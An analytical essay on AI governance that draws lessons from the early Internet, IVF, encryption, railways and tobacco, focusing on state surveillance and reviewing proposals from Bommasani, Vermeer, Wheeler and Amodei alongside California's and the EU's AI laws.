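Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, has more faith in politics. In *AI Needs You* (2024), which Chesterman (2026) reviews in *Silicon Sovereigns*, she argues that political leaders and ordinary citizens shaped the space race, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the early Internet. In Britain, for example, legislators allowed research on human embryos but banned experiments more than 14 days after fertilisation. An inspector can check whether researchers have kept to that limit, even if people disagree about whether 14 is the right number. "Mass surveillance" has no such clear boundary, though a limit on how many days an agency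 may keep data comes close.

The IVF case is weaker as an argument for acting early, because Parliament passed its law in 1990, 12 years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF. Chesterman calls Harding's examples "curious", partly because the openness she admires in the Internet also let surveillance tools spread. He says the problem is that users want limits on AI but lack leverage, while the technology companies that have it have little interest in limits that would reduce their profits. That is a fair description of the cookie dispute, although it leaves out governments that want the data themselves.

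### Whether the Internet was a missed opportunity

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on AI safety and asked for a study. Bommasani and colleagues published the resulting report in June 2025, and they treat the Internet as a warning. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers described its weaknesses for years. Even after the Morris worm, the authorities prosecuted the culprit but did not change the Internet's structure. By the time businesses moved in, the flaws were hard to fix. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that California has a "policy window" for AI that may close. They want companies to disclose more about their models, outsiders to test them, and the state to protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harm.

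They also argue that governments need not wait for harm before acting, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. This reasoning is sound when experts understand the mechanism, as Willis Ware understood wiretapping in 1967, but it helps less with risks that experts still dispute.

Their Internet case is about security flaws more than surveillance, and its figures are shaky. They put the cost of the missed opportunity at millions of dollars a year, then cite annual losses to consumers of 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of American GDP, which would be at least $250 billion. Neither figure separates the crimes that better protocols would have prevented from those that rely on deception. The chance to add safeguards was not entirely lost either, because engineers later encrypted most of the web. The addresses that remain readable, and so still expose metadata, are better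 evidence of lock-in.

Two other cases from Bommasani and colleagues, tobacco and energy, fit surveillance better. Tobacco companies publicly emphasised doubt about whether smoking was harmful while their own research confirmed that it was. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, but in 1980 the institute was still playing down the risk. The people who knew most had reasons to keep quiet, much as the NSA did about its collection of telephone records. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but the cases support their call for disclosure and independent checks.

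Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident, such as an AI-assisted weapon or cyberattack, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If an agency used a model to help profile every protester in California, that would not meet this definition. California's attempt to learn from the Internet therefore left out surveillance, even though Bommasani and colleagues had listed privacy violations among the harms with clear evidence.

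Defenders of permissive rules draw the opposite lesson from the same history. In 1997 the Clinton administration adopted the principle that the private sector should lead the development of online commerce. Vermeer suggests that the early Internet may be a best case for governance led by private organisations. The government paid for the research, became an early customer, and then let engineers and companies experiment. People could start an online encyclopedia or shop without permission, and many of the Internet's benefits came from that freedom.

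But a country can let anyone open a website and still forbid site owners to track visitors across other sites. The economic cost of such a ban is harder to estimate. In Google's tests, publishers earned less from advertisements without third-party cookies, so tracking probably did pay for some free services. Europe has had stricter privacy law than the United States since the 1990s and has produced fewer large Internet companies, though its many languages and smaller supply of venture capital may also explain the difference.

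Early rules can also be bad ones. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1980s federal law against hacking. Read literally, it threatened people with jail for sharing a password with their spouse or visiting non-work websites on an office computer. The Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021.

### Matching AI to an older technology

Vermeer proposes that governments decide which precedent to follow once they know more about AI. If AI turns out to be very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can count, they could copy the nuclear inspection system. If it poses little danger, they could leave it mostly to companies and standards bodies, as they did with the Internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, the best model may be genetic engineering, where respected institutions helped scientists agree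 on limits.

Vermeer uses encryption as an example of what to avoid. Export controls failed to keep strong encryption from people determined to get it, and they damaged security at home. Manufacturers had to support deliberately weak versions, some of which remained long after the controls ended. In 2023 researchers found related weaknesses in a radio standard that emergency services use in many countries. Vermeer expects similar trouble if governments try to control a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because people can copy them like any other file.

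The scheme is useful, but Vermeer assumes that the early Internet posed no obvious security risk, which Ware's 1967 paper contradicts. More seriously, all three options rely on governments wanting to reduce the danger, and with surveillance the government may be the customer. Vermeer traces the failure over encryption to a loss of agreement between officials, businesses and researchers, and advises policymakers to rebuild it for AI. That could settle a trade dispute, but an agreement between agencies and their suppliers would do little for the people under surveillance.

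Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, worries that governments can no longer steer AI at all. The American government kept some influence over the Internet's foundations because it had paid for them, whereas private companies built AI's foundations and produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models released in 2024. Kim is right about who owns the technology, but public ownership did not protect privacy on the early Internet. ARPA controlled its network but left encryption out, while the NSA kept the best equipment secret.

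Kim's proposed remedy does not require governments to own AI. When genetically modified crops appeared in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to show they were safe, rather than trying to build their own. Governments could set similar conditions for AI in public services. Before using a model, a police force might have to show how the model handles records about innocent people. Such a requirement would address surveillance more directly than most rules for developers.

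### Regulating effects and building resilience

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks governments should regulate the effects of AI rather than the technology itself. In Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, he compares regulating a technology to trying to regulate the wind instead of stormproofing houses. He writes that governments regulated the effects of railways, such as unfair prices and danger to workers, and not the tracks.

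The history only partly supports Wheeler's advice. In 1893 Congress sought to protect railway workers by regulating equipment. It required American railways to fit air brakes and automatic couplers because workers were losing their hands or dying while joining carriages. Wheeler's advice suits surveillance law in one respect. A rule against following someone for a month without a warrant could cover phone records, plate cameras and later technologies, whereas the 1928 ruling on wiretaps depended on whether agents had entered a building.

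But the effects of surveillance are harder to see than a railway accident, because most people never learn that an agency has searched for them. A law aimed at those effects therefore needs some technical requirements to make them visible, such as requiring agencies to log every search and let an outside inspector read the log.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They want serious reform of existing institutions and a wide range of defences, of which alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, is only one. They consider the most neglected defence to be resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, so he evidently sees no conflict between resilience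 and early rules for developers.

Institutional reform addresses a weakness in the surveillance cases. The Privacy Act has lacked a permanent supervisor since 1974, and a better AI model would not provide one. Resilience is harder to achieve, because the exposure of a medical record can't be undone the way a bank can refund stolen money. Here, resilience mostly means using encryption and early deletion to limit what can be exposed, and giving victims a practical way to sue.

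Slow organisations are not a dependable protection either. Federal agencies kept their files separate for decades, partly out of habit, until a president ordered them to share. DOGE staff had access to the personnel agency's records within weeks.

### Problems with arguing from history

People who study disasters usually find that somebody gave a warning. Suppose historians examine 20 technologies that did serious harm and find early warnings about 18 of them. This doesn't show that officials should have listened, because it leaves out warnings about technologies that turned out to be harmless. If experts also gave 162 of those, only 18 of the 180 warnings, or one in ten, were correct. A warning that is right one time in ten may still justify a cheap safeguard, but not an expensive ban.

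Brookings recounts some early alarms about new technology. An Ohio school board called the railway a device of Satan, and others feared that passing trains would stop hens from laying. In the sixteenth century a vicar told his congregation to root out printing before printing rooted them out. People probably remember these examples because they are entertaining, and they are hardly typical of expert warnings. The vicar was partly right, though, because printing did help to break the authority of the Church he was defending.

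Some alarms about surveillance are harder to classify, because whether a prediction was wrong or only early depends partly on when somebody checks it. When Westin and Baker visited computerised offices around 1970, they found little of the consolidation that critics had feared in 1966. An observer in 1972 could reasonably have called those critics alarmist, but they look farsighted after the 2025 orders to merge federal records. Wheeler's own reassurance that work on human-like AI was not advancing at the feared pace now looks much weaker. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI systems went from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading AI developers' software.

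Hindsight can also make a danger look less foreseeable than it was. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) usefully separates failures to detect a danger from failures to act on a known one, but it puts the Morris worm in the first group and claims that nobody had considered such an event plausible. Bommasani and colleagues are closer to the truth when they use the same worm to argue that researchers had identified the weaknesses long before. Morris himself had published a description of a flaw in one version of TCP three years earlier.

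Bommasani and colleagues treat the Internet as a missed opportunity, Vermeer treats it as a near-ideal partnership, and Harding treats it as a triumph of patient cooperation. Each can be right about a different part of its history. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar whose book Chesterman reviews in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, complains that responses to new technology often rest on "shallow analogies". Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend using several imperfect comparisons and noting where each one fails. That helps only if the writer includes cases that count against the conclusion. A more demanding test is whether the same cause is present in both cases. For example, the cookie dispute is much more relevant to AI if AI companies also have customers who object to a safeguard.

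### How AI differs from the early Internet

| | Early Internet | AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main developers | ARPA and its contractors | Private companies, a few of them well ahead |
| Can the maker withdraw it? | Not once other people's computers ran the protocols | Yes, if the company runs the model on its own computers |
| Copies beyond the maker's control | Anyone could use the published protocols | Open-weight models, and copies installed for customers |
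| Speed of adoption | 14 years from the first ARPANET link to the switch to TCP/IP | ChatGPT had 100 million users in two months |
| Government's interest | Paid for the network and kept its best encryption secret | Buys models, and may also regulate them |

The ability to withdraw a product is the most hopeful difference. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user overnight or cut off a customer who misuses it. ARPA's engineers had no similar control once thousands of sites depended on their protocols. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that developers can test AI systems in isolation and have more control over how they release them.

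This control ends when someone else has the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. The California report's list of leading models in March 2025 included open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. An agency can run such a model on its own machines and remove many of the restrictions its developer trained into it. Even Anthropic, which does not publish its weights, cannot see or stop what the Pentagon does with an installed copy of Claude. Developers are therefore least able to cut off the most important surveillance customers.

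Officials can inspect and regulate a handful of AI developers more easily than millions of websites. But an older model that can summarise a message and list the people in it is good enough for surveillance, and many more organisations can supply such a model than can supply the best ones.

The ChatGPT figure, from Vykhrest's *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025), overstates the contrast in speed because ChatGPT's users already had computers and Internet connections, while ARPA had to build a network first. Still, such fast adoption may leave legislators much less time before people and businesses depend on a product. Vykhrest, who has worked on safety at TikTok, adds that retrofitting safety is "exponentially costlier" than designing it in, but gives no measurements. Third-party cookies fit this claim much better than web encryption does. Encryption is a counterexample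 because free certificates and automatic software made the retrofit cheap for each site.

Governments have also taken an interest in AI sooner than they did in the Internet. Clark told Klym that officials noticed the Internet's social effects around 2010, some 15 years after it became commercial, but noticed AI much earlier in its life. His date is a little late, since the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a privacy law in 2000. That request also shows that a government can notice a problem long before it legislates. Even a government that takes an interest may have conflicting aims, as the US government did when it protected its own messages with encryption but tried to keep strong encryption from spreading.

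### Attempts to act earlier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), arguing that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on how carefully companies build and test their models. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the leading companies. Under his proposals, the government could block training it judged too risky, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

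Outside testing would address the problem in the tobacco case, where companies controlled the evidence about their own product. The power to block training would go further by letting officials act before anyone depended on the model. But they would have to judge a system that does not yet exist, which is the information problem in Collingridge's dilemma.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported the September call, according to the news site Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests. Large companies can benefit from strict rules that their smaller rivals cannot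 afford. If testing costs $5 million, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1 per cent of it, while one with $10 million spends half.

The objection is serious, but it applies to some designs more than others. California's law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which largely protects start-ups. A power to stop risky training would also bind Anthropic. The greater danger is that the leading companies will help write the tests and choose the testers. Britain's competition authority dealt with a similar conflict of interest over Google's privacy tools by supervising their design instead of rejecting them.

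Whatever their merits, most of these efforts have little to do with surveillance.

| Measure | Status | What it requires | Does it cover surveillance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's prohibitions | Applied since February 2025 | No indiscriminate copying of faces, and strict limits on live police searches | Yes, but not for national security |
| EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful models | Applied since August 2025 | Testing, reducing large-scale risks and reporting serious incidents | Indirectly, as a possible risk to fundamental rights |
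| California's law | In force since January 2026 | Published safety plans and incident reports | No |
| Amodei's proposals | Published in November 2026 | Risk assessment, outside testing and power to block training | Not directly |
| Senator Slotkin's bill | Introduced in March 2026 | No domestic mass surveillance with AI by the Pentagon | Yes, for one department |

The risks Amodei listed in September were loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. The list did not include surveillance, though Anthropic clearly cares about it, having spent much of the year in court over it. Tests before release are a poor way to prevent surveillance. An evaluator can check whether a model will help a stranger build a weapon, but summarising messages is an ordinary task, and whether it amounts to surveillance depends on whose messages they are and who is asking.

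A government with the power to block training could also misuse it. The Pentagon has already threatened Anthropic with a supply-chain designation, and officials who could also halt the company's next model could make a stronger threat. A law like the one Amodei suggests would need to keep the decision to block training away from the agencies that buy AI, and let a court review it quickly.

Federal AI legislation has largely stalled. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, even if the White House resists. The new Congress will also have to decide what to do about surveillance by March, unless the current one renews Section 702 first.
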